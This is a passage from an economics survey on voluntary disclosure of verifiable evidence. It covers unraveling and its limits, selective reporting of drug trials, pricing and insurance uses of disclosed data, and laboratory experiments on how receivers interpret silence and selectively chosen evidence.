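In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study the same pressure when tests sometimes produce no result and sellers can choose between tests. Their example is a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before going on the job market. If she doesn't mention a reply, employers can't tell whether the journal rejected the paper, hasn't answered yet or never received it.

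In this model, sellers choose the test that leads buyers to pay the least to a silent seller. Suppose one test gives a result half the time and another gives one nine times out of ten. In Dye's uniform example, buyers pay a silent seller 0.41 if they expect the first test and 0.24 if they expect the second. If they expect the first, a seller can secretly take the second. She will have a good result to show more often and will still get 0.41 when she doesn't, so she averages 0.57 instead of the 0.50 she would get with the first test. Buyers therefore expect the more reliable test, and sellers have to take it.

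This pressure pushes sellers toward more reliable tests, but not toward more detailed ones. The price a seller gets without showing a result depends only on which results sellers hide, so sellers gain nothing from a finer scale for the results they show. DeMarzo and colleagues expect sellers to choose simple pass/fail tests if these are cheaper, with a pass mark that is too low. In the uniform example, with a test that yields a result nine times in ten, the seller's preferred pass mark is 0.24, and prices then account for 37 percent of the variance in quality. A pass mark of 0.5 would raise that to 61 percent.

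*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) lets the sender design any test but limits what she can prove about the result. In the main example, a product is good with probability 1/4. The sender earns 0 if the receiver's estimate of that probability is below 0.4, 1 if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or more. She can obtain a certificate if her own estimate, after her research, is 0.5 or higher.

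If the receiver could watch the sender's research, she would choose a test whose good result raises the probability to exactly 0.8. That result would occur 31 percent of the time and earn her 0.94 on average. But the receiver can't watch, and the certificate looks the same whether she found 0.8 or 0.5, so she would secretly loosen the test to get a good result more often. The receiver expects this and treats every certificate as worth 0.5, the lowest probability it can indicate. The sender then does best with a test that reaches 0.5 half the time, which earns her 0.5 on average.

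In this equilibrium, the receiver is as skeptical as the evidence allows, and she learns everything the sender knows. Escudé proves that this holds generally, as long as the sender can prove something good enough to improve on her starting position. But the sender determines how much there is to know by choosing the test, and here she has chosen a weak one.

### Extra tests that nobody sees

Drug companies must register some clinical trials in advance and report the results. They can also run trials after a drug is approved. The law requires them to report those too, but some companies have delayed or concealed the findings. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* cites two cases. Merck delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and legal filings revealed that GSK had concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts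 in teenagers.

The possibility of hidden trials can hurt a company that has none. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to some patients if they think it is at least 1/3 likely to be good, and widely if they think it is more than 2/3 likely. A registered trial leaves the probability at 1/3. Half of all companies can afford a second, private trial that shows whether the drug is good, and they publish it only if the drug is good. If a company publishes no second trial, doctors lower their estimate from 1/3 to 1/5 and stop prescribing its drug, even if the company could not afford a second trial.

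This happens only if the first result leaves the sender something to gain. The prosecutor who designs his investigation in advance is safe, because an incriminating result already gets him a conviction and an exonerating one leaves no doubt that the defendant is innocent. A drug company is also safe if doctors know that it can run at most three more trials, because it can run three uninformative trials and publish them all, which proves that it hid none.

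### Registers, cheaper proof and higher standards

A public register of tests turns Dye's problem back into the one that Grossman and Milgrom solved. If a laboratory lists every seller it has tested, buyers can treat a listed seller's silence as bad news and pay an unlisted seller the average. If 99 percent of sellers have proof, the register raises the price a seller without it receives from 0.09 to 0.5. But the register has to be nearly complete, because the share of sellers who stay silent varies roughly with the square root of the share with a believable excuse. Cutting the share with an excuse from 1 percent to a quarter of 1 percent only halves the share who stay silent.

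Registering a test beforehand also shows what the sender meant to find out. A register can show that a result is missing, but someone still has to act on that. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* cites a study which found that only 40.9 percent of the trials required by American law to report results in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year deadline.

Lowering the cost of proof has a more predictable effect. In the uniform example, halving the cost halves the share of sellers who hide. But average spending on proof, the waste that worried Jovanovic, can still rise because more sellers pay. Cutting the cost from 0.4 to 0.25 raises it from 0.08 to 0.125 per seller.

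These remedies work best when the evidence already exists. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study a sender who decides what evidence to look for. They find that the receiver is better off if certification costs something, and always prefers the sender to gather her evidence unobserved. The fee probably helps because it makes weak findings not worth certifying, so the sender looks for stronger ones. The preference for unobserved research doesn't carry over to Escudé's example, where the receiver would have learned more by watching, so the case for letting the receiver watch depends on what the sender can certify.

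Escudé's own remedy is to limit what can be certified. Suppose the only certificate available requires proof that the product is certainly good. The sender then gains nothing from a weak test, so she finds out the truth and reveals it. She earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 under the easier certificate. If she could certify any finding exactly, she would earn 0.94, but she would stop her research once the probability that the product was good reached 0.8, and the receiver could never be certain that a product was good.

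## Senders who lose by being known

A sender may prefer to hide evidence even when showing it costs nothing. In the five-grade example, every seller gains when buyers can tell her from a worse one, so some member of every pool wants to leave it. A shopper who would pay double the marked price does not want to prove it, because the shop could then charge her more. Other senders want to mislead in different directions, so a listener who is ready to assume the worst about a silent sender may not know what the worst is.

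### Which type to assume

In the five-grade example, the worst-case type is always the lowest grade that fits the seller's claim. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extended Milgrom's result to senders whose preferences depend on their type, for whom the worst case need not be the lowest type. *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) restates Seidmann and Winter's condition: when every type can prove exactly what it is, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if the receiver has a worst-case reading of every possible message.

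In Mathis's example, a patient asks a doctor for a diagnosis before deciding how much surgery to authorize. Both want more surgery for a worse illness, but the patient wants more than the doctor does when the illness is mild, and less when it is severe. Suppose severity runs from 2 to 8, and the patient wants an operation whose size equals the severity. The doctor agrees at a severity of 5, but prefers an operation of size 3.5 at a severity of 4, and size 8 at a severity of 7.

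If the doctor says only that the severity is "between 3 and 8", the patient should assume 5. A doctor who found a 4 then gets an operation of 5, although he wanted 3.5 and could have had 4 by proving the diagnosis. A doctor who found a 7 also gets 5, but could have had 7 by proving it. The worst-case type is always the one in the claimed range nearest to 5, so the patient reads "at least 6" as 6 and "at most 4" as 4. Pools break up too, because the doctor with the most extreme diagnosis in a pool would rather prove it than accept an operation of average size.

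### Who would like to pass for whom

The worst-case type is harder to find when senders' wishes follow no obvious order. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) offer a general method in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*. They represent each type as a point and draw an arrow from one type to another if the first would do better by passing for the second than if everyone knew the truth. A worst-case type in a group is one that no arrow from another type in the group points to.

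```
Three grades of quality           Three restaurant jobs

grade 1 -----> grade 2            driver -----> cook
   |              |                  ^            |
   |              v                  |            v
   +---------> grade 3               +-------- cashier
```

The graph on the left is a short version of the five-grade example. No arrow points to grade 1, so grade 1 is the worst-case type when a seller is silent.

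The graph on the right describes a restaurant whose owner wants to give each new employee the job she does best. Every employee can prove which job that is, but the best drivers would rather cook, the best cooks would rather be cashiers, and the best cashiers would rather drive. Suppose each employee values the job she wants at 3, the job she does best at 1 and the remaining job at 0.

An arrow reaches every type, so the owner can't safely assume that silent employees are of any one type. If he assumes they are cooks, the best drivers will keep quiet and get the job they want. Choosing a job for silent employees at random doesn't help either. Each job is worth 3 to one type, 1 to another and 0 to the third, so whatever odds the owner uses, the three types' expected values from silence add up to 4. Under full disclosure, their values add up to 3, so at least one type gains by keeping quiet,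 and full disclosure is not an equilibrium.

The owner could solve his problem with an application form that requires everyone to rule out at least one job. If an employee proves only that she is a driver or a cook, he can assume that she is a driver, because cooks do not want to drive. Full disclosure fails because employees can also say nothing. Hagenbach and colleagues show that adding a message can prevent full disclosure in this way, but only when the graph has a cycle.

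Any finite group without cycles has a worst-case type, a member whom nobody else in the group wants to pass for. You can find one by starting with any member and repeatedly moving to another who would like to pass for the current one. Without cycles you can never return to a type you have left, so you must eventually stop at a worst-case type. For a fully revealing equilibrium to exist, each type also needs a message of her own that rules out everyone who would like to pass for her, as "at least t" does for a seller of quality t. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that this is the only further condition in a graph without cycles.

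Their theorem covers any number of players who publish their evidence at the same time and then act on it. The arrows then depend on how the others would respond. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price equal to 12 minus their total output. One firm's cost is either 0 or 3 per unit, and its rival has no costs. If the rival knows that the firm's cost is 3, the rival produces 5 units and the firm earns 4. If the rival wrongly believed that the cost was 0, it would produce only 4 units, and the firm could earn 6.25. A low-cost firm would not want to be mistaken for a high-cost one, because its profit would fall from 16 to 12.25. The only arrow runs from high cost to low, so the rival can treat silence as a sign of high costs, and a low-cost firm will disclose its cost.

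Hagenbach and colleagues show that if several listeners each blame an unexpected message on a single type, they must all blame the same one, whatever else each of them knows.

They apply the theorem to a parliament that debates a proposal before voting on it. Members and expert witnesses each have some evidence. Stronger evidence makes the proposal more attractive to all of them, but some need much more convincing than others. As with the doctor, the stronger a member's evidence is, the more he gains by overstating it, so there are no cycles. If the members' pieces of evidence are independent, there is an equilibrium in which the debate reveals all the evidence, even though the members disagree about how to vote.

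A cycle does not always make full disclosure impossible. In another example from the same paper, an adviser knows which of two policies suits the public and secretly favors one of them. Advisers who favor the wrong policy would like to pass for each other, which makes a cycle. Suppose, though, that the receiver can also do nothing and prefers that to choosing at random, while every adviser prefers either policy to inaction. The receiver can then respond to silence by doing nothing. Because every adviser dislikes that response, full disclosure no longer requires a type that nobody wants to pass for. Cycles still seem to matter in practice. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* that receivers did better in games without cycles and senders did better in games with them.

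### An incumbent with two equally bad truths

The centrist incumbent from the earlier example knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would suit the times, and a voter who finds out will replace him. He loses office whichever challenger she thinks would suit the times, so he gains nothing by convincing her of the wrong one, and his graph has no arrows. Without arrows there are no cycles, so full disclosure is an equilibrium in which either type can serve as the worst case.

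But the arrows show only who would like to pass for whom, and the incumbent wants the voter to remain unsure which challenger is better. The voter values keeping him at 0.9, so she will replace a silent incumbent only if she is at least 90 percent sure which challenger is better. Suppose people come to believe that silence points to the left-wing challenger, and that every incumbent who knows this challenger is better does stay silent. Incumbents who know that the right-wing challenger is better lose nothing by staying silent too, since telling the truth would cost them their office. If more than one in nine of them does so, the voter's confidence falls below 90 percent and she re-elects silent incumbents.

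Gieczewski and Titova note that the usual tests for implausible beliefs do not help here, because they rely on one type having more reason than the other to make an unexpected move, and neither does. Their own test, *coalition-proofness*, applies to groups of types. An equilibrium fails it if some group could announce a new way of reporting that would benefit every member once the receiver understood exactly who had joined, and no type outside the group would be both willing and able to join.

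Both types of incumbent can form such a group by announcing that they will say nothing, which rules out every equilibrium except the silent one. The voter gets 0.9 instead of the 1 she would get from full disclosure, but she has no good reason to doubt the announcement, because an incumbent would make it whatever he knew.

The test does not favor silence in general. Gieczewski and Titova show that a coalition-proof equilibrium can be built in steps. Each step removes, from the types that remain, the group that can secure the highest payoff with evidence none of the others can produce. In the five-grade example, type 5 leaves first, then type 4, and so on down, which is unraveling. The two types of incumbent leave in the same step.

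When a sender wants to reveal one fact and hide another, the test selects an equilibrium in which she does both. In another of their examples, a sender has high or low quality and a second trait, A or B, that she wants to keep private. All four combinations are equally likely. Her payoff is 0.71 if the receiver learns nothing, 1 if he learns only that her quality is high, and 0 if he learns only that it is low. If he also learns her second trait, she loses 2. Senders do best on average if they all stay silent, but high-quality senders can raise their payoff from 0.71 to 1 by proving their quality and nothing else. They do this in the coalition-proof equilibrium, so the receiver learns every sender's quality but not her second trait.

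The test cannot always predict behavior. It applies only when senders of every type want the same response from the receiver. Even then, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist if there are three or more types, because each equilibrium may give some group a reason to deviate.

### When the truth sets the price

A sender may also stay silent because the receiver would use the truth against her. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) reverses the usual roles by giving the evidence to the buyer, and a monopolist responds with a price. The product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she buys if the price is no higher than that value. The seller has no costs.

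If buyers say nothing, a fraction 1 − p of them buy at price p, and the seller earns p(1 − p) on average. His profit is highest at a price of 1/2, where it is 1/4. Buyers with values above 1/2 keep the difference between their value and the price, which averages 1/8 over all buyers, and the rest buy nothing. If every buyer proves her exact value, the seller charges her that amount. Everyone buys, the seller earns 1/2 on average, and buyers keep nothing.

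Now suppose each buyer proves only which of a series of halving intervals contains her value: 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on. In the top group, any price p of at least 1/2 attracts a fraction 2(1 − p) and earns 2p(1 − p), which falls as p rises. The seller therefore charges 1/2 and sells to the whole group. The same calculation on a smaller scale leads him to charge the lowest value in every other group. Half of all buyers pay 1/2, a quarter pay 1/4, an eighth pay 1/8, and so on, which gives an average price of

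1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

| What buyers prove | Buyers' average surplus | Seller's average profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Their exact value | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Which halving interval they are in | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Buyers with values above 1/2 pay the same price as they would under silence. Buyers with lower values now buy too, which adds 1/8 to total surplus. The seller gets two thirds of this gain and the buyers get one third.

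The intervals do not unravel. A buyer whose value is 0.6 would like to pay 1/4, but she cannot prove that her value is below 1/2. If she proves that it is 0.6, she pays 0.6. If she sends an unexpected message, such as "between 0.5 and 0.6", the seller assumes the highest value that fits, the opposite of the skeptical assumption in the five-grade example. The buyer who would most like to stand out from the top group is the one with the lowest value in it, just above 1/2. Proving her value would not lower her price, because the group already pays 1/2, so no buyer has a reason to leave the group first.

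In the earlier example, which Titova and Zhang helped to explain, the buyer could only take or leave a fixed price. Pools survived because the buyer, as receiver, had too few responses to reward further proof. Here the seller can charge any price, which makes full proof worthless to the buyer.

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman show that no other division into intervals leaves buyers with more on average in this example. But in another equilibrium, the seller assumes that a silent buyer's value is 1, so every buyer may as well reveal her exact value. Buyers as a group then lose the 1/8 they had when they could prove nothing.

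Buyers also need to be able to make partial statements. Suppose a buyer can only reveal everything or nothing, as when a website asks her to accept or refuse tracking. Any buyer whose value is above the price charged to silent buyers stays silent, because revealing her value would leave her with no surplus. If that price were below 1/2, the seller would gain by raising it, because all the buyers with values above it are silent. Silent buyers therefore pay at least 1/2, so a right to refuse tracking by a monopolist leaves no buyer better off than she would be if nobody could reveal anything.

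Competition changes this result, so the truth about a buyer hurts her mainly when the seller who learns it has no rival. Suppose two shops stand at opposite ends of a street two miles long, and a buyer pays the shop's price plus 1 for each mile she travels. If the shops know nothing about where she lives, each charges 2. Now suppose buyers can prove their addresses. A buyer in the quarter of the street nearest one shop proves hers to the distant shop and hides it from the near one. The distant shop cuts its price to 0 to try to win her, so the near shop can charge her only 1. Buyers in the middle half of the street prove their addresses to both shops and pay at most 1. Every buyer gains, even though she can reveal only her exact address or nothing. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman find the same effect with more than two sellers.

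### Why so many outcomes can survive

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang worked out how far the pricing example generalizes. They compare disclosure with *information design*, in which someone commits in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn, as the prosecutor did when he designed his investigation. They prove that, under three assumptions, for any such rule the disclosure game has an equilibrium in which the sender's and receiver's average payoffs are as close as one likes to those the rule produces, even though the sender commits to nothing in advance.

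They assume that the sender never does better by proving her exact type than by leaving the receiver uncertain. A monopolist's customer meets this condition. A seller who knows her value leaves her with no gain, and she can do no worse when the seller is uncertain because she can always refuse to buy. They also assume that every message has a worst-case type, which in this example is the buyer with the highest value. Finally, they assume that types vary smoothly and that, when the receiver is indifferent between two responses, a slight change in his beliefs can tip him either way.

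The proof starts with rules that sort types into separate groups and tell the receiver only which group the sender is in. In the disclosure game, each sender can prove her group herself. If she sends any other message, the receiver treats her as the worst-case type. She then gets no more than she would by proving her exact type, which in turn gets her no more than proving only her group, so she stays in her group. The same skepticism that helps drive sellers to reveal everything in the five-grade example can therefore sustain almost any grouping here.

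Some rules treat identical types differently. For instance, a rule might reveal half of the buyers with a certain value to the seller and hide the other half among buyers with low values. A sender will follow such a rule only if both treatments are equally good for her, because otherwise she would always choose the better one. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang avoid this problem by dividing the range of types into very small pieces and assigning neighboring pieces to different groups. Types in neighboring pieces are nearly identical, so the result is nearly the same as splitting a single type.

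This step fails if there are only a few types. Suppose half of all buyers value a product at $1 and half at $3. Without any information, the seller charges $3 and earns $1.50 per buyer on average, and buyers keep nothing. A designer could group all of the $1 buyers with half of the $3 buyers. The seller would then earn as much from that group by charging $1 as by charging $3, so he would be willing to charge $1, and buyers would gain $0.50 on average. But if buyers control disclosure, every $3 buyer joins the group offered $1, and the price returns to $3. If the higher values ranged from $2.90 to $3.10, the group could include only the higher-value buyers below $3, and a buyer who valued the product at $3.05 could not prove that she belonged to it.

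In the example with values from 0 to 1, buyers' average surplus under the theorem can be anything from 0 to just under 1/4, compared with a maximum of 1/6 when they can prove only intervals. The additional surplus comes from groups of buyers with very different values. Suppose a group contains two buyers worth about 0.25 for every buyer worth about 0.75. The seller earns about 0.25 per buyer either by selling to everyone at the low price or by selling to a third of them at the high price. If he charges the low price, the high-value buyers save about 0.50 each.

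Because the theory allows so many outcomes, its predictions are weak. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang try to narrow them down with a form of the truth-leaning condition from evidence games, in which senders get a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth. This rules out any equilibrium in which a buyer goes without the product, because she would have nothing to lose by proving her value and collecting the bonus. Total surplus must then be 1/2. But the condition does not determine how buyers and the seller divide it, and the seller may still take nearly all of it. Which equilibrium arises could depend on who sets conventions such as the categories on standard certificates of income or age. A public agency might choose categories that helped buyers, and a large seller would probably choose different ones.

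### Pressure to reveal

The same problem arises in insurance, where the stakes are higher. A monopoly insurer that knows a customer's exact risk can offer her a contract that leaves her no better off than she would be without insurance. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang show that their theorem applies here. Customers who can make statements like "my test is one of these results" might do nearly as well as under the best rule a designer could choose for them. But they might also end up in an equilibrium where they must reveal everything and would have been better off if disclosure were banned.

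With several insurers, low-risk customers do gain when insurers can identify them, so disclosure unravels as Grossman described, and those with bad news lose. Suppose competing insurers sell cover at cost. Nine people in ten will need $1,000 of care a year, and the tenth, who has a harmful gene, will need $10,000. If nobody can show a test result, everyone pays $1,900. Once the nine can show clean tests, they each pay $1,000, which saves them $900, and the tenth pays $10,000 whether or not she shows her test, which is $8,100 more than before. The average premium is still $1,900, but people are no longer insured against having the gene. Most of them would probably have preferred the common price before they knew their results.

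In 2008, the US Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which forbids health insurers to base their contracts on the results of genetic tests. A clean test then brings no discount, so the nine have no reason to show theirs, and an insurer has no reason to penalize silence. But if people can choose whether to insure, some of the nine may decide that $1,900 is too much and go without cover, which raises the price for everyone who stays. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang mention wider coverage as one of the arguments for letting people disclose.

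In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) argued that easy verification would spread this pressure to much of the economy. One of his examples is a car insurer that gave discounts of up to 25 percent to customers who let a device record their driving. Careful drivers accept the device first, for the discount. As more of them do, refusing begins to look like an admission of bad driving. Peppet also quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico. The executive expected everyone to enroll eventually because opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

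Privacy law had mostly tried to give people control over their own information. Peppet objects that control does not protect someone in this position. An employer or insurer can ask for her records because she can hand them over, and it will draw its own conclusions if she refuses. Rules that require informed consent don't help, since a person can understand what she is giving up and still find that refusing would leave her worse off. The pricing example qualifies this argument. Control can help a buyer who faces a monopolist, but only if she can reveal part of the truth and the seller interprets her partial statement in her favor.

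People can feel the same pressure when nobody can check what they say. One of Peppet's students complained that another woman was telling every employer who interviewed her that she did not want children in the next five years. The student felt that she now had to say something similar, whether or not it was true. In equilibrium, employers should ignore such statements, because any candidate can make them. But if employers believe them, saying nothing hurts a candidate's chances, and honest candidates who want children do worse than those willing to lie.

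Peppet admits that it is hard to say exactly how people are harmed when they disclose under this kind of pressure. A reckless driver has no obvious right to make careful drivers pay for her accidents. Monitoring can also improve behavior, and one customer said that knowing about the device in his car kept him on his best behavior. This argument is much weaker for genes, which monitoring can't change. It therefore seems reasonable to let car insurers reward safe driving but forbid health insurers to use genetic tests.

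Peppet distinguishes three kinds of legal rule that could limit unraveling, which he calls "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use". A rule against asking is the weakest, because the nine people with clean tests can still volunteer their results. A rule against telling would stop them, but it would also restrict what people may say about themselves. The 2008 law is a rule against use, which removes the reward for disclosing and leaves people free to talk. It works only if someone can detect an insurer that secretly lets test results affect its prices. Private parties can sometimes achieve the same thing through conditional disclosure, where one side reveals information only if the other is bound to use it in an agreed way. A state that fears an enemy would exploit proof of its military strength would need such a guarantee.

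## Whether people treat silence as bad news

Unraveling depends on buyers assuming the worst about a silent seller, and on sellers expecting them to. It is hard to tell in a market whether buyers do this, because sellers may have other reasons to keep quiet even when buyers are fully skeptical. A seller may have no evidence, showing it may cost too much, or she may be worse off if buyers know the truth about her. A laboratory experiment can rule out these reasons. The experimenter gives every sender proof that is free to show, pays her more the better the receiver thinks of her, and tells everybody the rules. If senders still keep quiet and gain by it, the receivers are probably not skeptical enough.

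### A secret number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment of this kind. A sender who knew a secret number could show it or say nothing, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more the more accurate the guess was, and the sender earned more the higher it was. By the argument for the five grades of quality, all senders except those with the lowest number should have shown theirs. Instead, senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones.

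Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers what they expected. Senders who expected generous guesses after silence withheld more, and on average senders predicted the guesses correctly, so their silence was mostly a sensible response to the receivers they faced. Receivers' guesses followed their own stated beliefs, so their mistakes were not just carelessness. Without repeated feedback, many receivers thought too well of silent senders.

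Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, used the same game in Munich as one half of a larger experiment with 158 people. In this half, 78 people played 15 rounds, each time with a randomly chosen partner. The number was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. After each round, both players saw the number and the guess. The share of senders who showed their number changed as they gained experience:

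| Sender's number | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 21% | 39% | 67% |
| 3 | 71% | 92% | 85% |
| 4 | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 93% |

When the sender showed a number, every receiver understood it. When the sender showed nothing, receivers guessed 1.65 on average, and the true average was 1.25. Someone who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 2.5, so on average receivers were far from gullible. But their guesses clustered around two values, one close to the truth and the other at exactly 2.5, so some receivers reasoned almost perfectly and others took silence to mean nothing.

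Senders with a 2 had more reason to show their number as receivers' guesses about silent senders fell. In the first five rounds, those guesses averaged 1.9, so showing a 2 gained almost nothing. In the last five rounds, they averaged only 1.35, and two thirds of the senders with a 2 showed it.

### How many sellers a few trusting buyers can shelter

The effect of such receivers is easy to calculate. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and every seller can prove hers for free. Each seller meets one buyer at random, who pays what she thinks the product is worth. A share n of buyers are naive and read silence as average quality, ½. The others know that only sellers below some threshold t keep quiet, so they pay t/2. A seller exactly at the threshold must get the same from silence as from disclosure:

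n × ½ + (1 − n) × t/2 = t.

The solution is t = n/(1 + n).

| Naive buyers | Sellers who stay silent | Average quality of a silent seller | What a naive buyer overpays her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a quarter of buyers are naive, the lowest-quality fifth of sellers can benefit from staying silent. Skeptical buyers partly protect naive ones, because their skepticism leads the other four fifths to disclose. When most buyers are skeptical, a naive buyer seldom meets a silent seller, but when she does, she overestimates the seller's quality by more than she would if most buyers were naive.

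Naive buyers reduce disclosure less than doubt about whether the seller has evidence does. In Dye's model, if 1 percent of sellers have no evidence, another 9 percent can hide theirs. If 1 percent of buyers are naive, only about 1 percent of sellers hide theirs. This is because sellers without evidence become a larger share of the silent group as others disclose, while naive buyers remain 1 percent of buyers.

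When quality comes in steps, a small naive minority may have no effect. In the Munich experiment, which used six numbers, a sender with a 1 gains from silence only if at least a quarter of receivers are naive. Deversi and colleagues counted receivers as naive if they guessed the exact midpoint in at least 15 percent of the rounds where the sender was silent or vague. By that measure, 43 percent were naive. At that share, their model predicts that senders with a 0 or a 1 will keep quiet and all others will disclose, and by the last rounds most senders were doing this.

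### "One of the top ten"

Most sellers can make a true but vague claim instead of giving an exact figure or staying silent. A college that ranks tenth can call itself a top-ten college, and a researcher whose result barely passes the usual test can report it as "significant at the 5 percent level" without giving the p-value. In theory, skeptical readers assume the least favorable value that fits each claim, so sellers gain nothing by being vague.

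In the other half of the Munich experiment, 80 people played a version in which a sender could name any range that contained her number. The best way to exploit a naive receiver is to name a range from one's own number up to 5. For example, a sender with a 2 who says "between 2 and 5" leads a naive receiver to guess 3.5. Senders with a 2, 3 or 4 most often named such a range, and senders with a 5, who had no room to exaggerate, most often showed their number. Senders with a 1 more often said nothing. When senders were silent or vague, their true number lay 13 percent of the way up the range on average, and receivers guessed 25 percent of the way up.

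A rule that bans vague claims therefore has two effects. Some senders who would have named a range now say nothing, which costs skeptical receivers information, since they could read the range correctly. Naive receivers gain, because they understand exact figures and meet fewer flattering ranges. In the model, when senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent under the stricter rule, the average errors are:

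| What the sender may say | Naive receiver's error | Skeptical receiver's error |
|---|---|---|
| Any true range | 1.25 | 0 |
| The exact number or nothing | 0.67 | 0.17 |

With 43 percent naive receivers, the stricter rule reduces the average error from 0.54 to 0.38. Deversi and colleagues prove that, in their game, the rule improves the average receiver's accuracy whatever the share of naive receivers. If few receivers are naive, nearly every sender discloses anyway, so the skeptical receivers lose almost no accuracy.

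The experiment supports the first half of this better than the second. Naive receivers' errors were a quarter of a point smaller under the stricter rule. Across all receivers, the improvement was only 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from chance. It grew to 0.16 and became statistically significant when Deversi and colleagues dropped the 30 percent of rounds in which the sender did not behave as the model predicts. The overall improvement was small partly because a few senders, nearly all of them under the stricter rule, held a 5 and hid it. Professional marketers would seldom make that mistake, so excluding it is defensible, but this explanation came after the results and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

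Some institutions already have such rules. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest gives each product an exact mark and a category such as "very good", and a manufacturer may not advertise the category without the mark. Several scientific journals require exact test statistics for the same reason.

### Evidence that the sender picked

In the cases so far, the receiver had to notice that something was missing. When a sender shows a few good items from a large collection, nothing is obviously missing, and the receiver has to think about the items the sender left out.

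*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 students in New York. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls carried an A and 10 percent a D, with Bs and Cs in between. In the yellow urn, these proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's color and some balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to the receiver. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate was. The sender could show at most one ball in some versions and at most three in others. The number of balls drawn also varied, and was either 10, 50 or only as many as the sender could show. Everyone played 30 rounds and knew how many balls the sender had.

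When senders had only as many balls as they could show, they often hid bad ones, showing about two thirds of what they could. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they had enough good ones that they didn't need to stay silent, so they picked the best and showed nearly the full number every time.

Receivers understood part of this. When a sender's only ball was an A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82 percent on average, which is what the proportions in the urns imply. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they said 64 percent. That is a sensible direction to move, but not far enough. Fifty draws from the yellow urn include at least one A 99.5 percent of the time, so if every sender showed her best ball, an A would prove nothing and the right answer would be 50 percent. (It was a little higher in practice, because some senders held back.)

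Farina and colleagues compared receivers' answers with the best possible answers given what senders did. Receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points after complete silence, and by 5 to 12 points after seeing evidence the sender had picked. They did better when they saw everything the sender had. The two errors were similar in size, but picked evidence did more harm overall because receivers saw it far more often.

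A minority of senders chose not to mislead anyone. When the urn was yellow, they showed poor balls although they had better ones, which cost them money. When senders could show three balls out of 10, these honest senders were 9 percent of the total and averaged 32 points a round, compared with 60 for those who always showed their best balls. Because of the honest senders, the messages contained more information than the theory predicts, especially when there were 50 balls, but receivers did not use much of it. With three balls shown out of 50, the receivers' answers had a correlation of 0.15 with the truth. The theory predicts 0.22, and a receiver who made the best use of the messages would have reached 0.39.

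Most earlier disclosure experiments could not have found this kind of candor, because the theory predicts full disclosure and senders can only fall short of it. Experiments on cheap talk usually find that senders reveal more than theory predicts, and experiments on evidence usually find that they reveal less, but this contrast may be partly due to how much disclosure each theory predicts.

### When the receiver can check one claim

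Burdea and colleagues compared evidence with unverified claims in a laboratory version of Glazer and Rubinstein's hiring problem. Each of 540 participants in Nottingham played 30 rounds. The sender held two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand, and accepting was correct if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender wanted acceptance every time. In one version the receiver had only the sender's word, in another she chose one card to look at, and in a third the sender chose which card to show her.

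| What the receiver could see | Correct decisions | Prediction of the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No card | 52% | 56% |
| A card she chose | 78% | 81% |
| A card the sender chose | 77% | 81% |

Without evidence, receivers did slightly worse than if they had rejected every hand, which would have been right 56 percent of the time. About one sender in eight admitted to a bad hand, and a receiver who made the best use of what senders said would have been right 63 percent of the time. Evidence raised receivers' success by about 25 percentage points, although it hardly changed how often senders with bad hands told the truth. Most of the gain came from what the card showed.

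Receivers also took into account who had chosen the card. Senders who could choose showed the higher card 96 percent of the time. For cards between 3 and 7, receivers accepted less often when the sender had chosen the card than when they had chosen it themselves, as they should. They still accepted more than 40 percent of the hands in which the sender showed a 6, though they would have done better to reject them.

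When receivers chose which card to check, they picked the one with the higher claim only about two thirds of the time, although checking it every time would have matched the best equilibrium. They seem to have been trying to catch liars. They found a false claim in 30 percent of their checks and rejected nearly all of those hands. Receivers did about as well when the sender chose the card, so they gained little from choosing it themselves.

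In Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's experiment, senders could also make partial statements. They disclosed everything when their interests matched the receiver's and were vague otherwise. Receivers took the evidence into account, though less successfully in the games with cycles.

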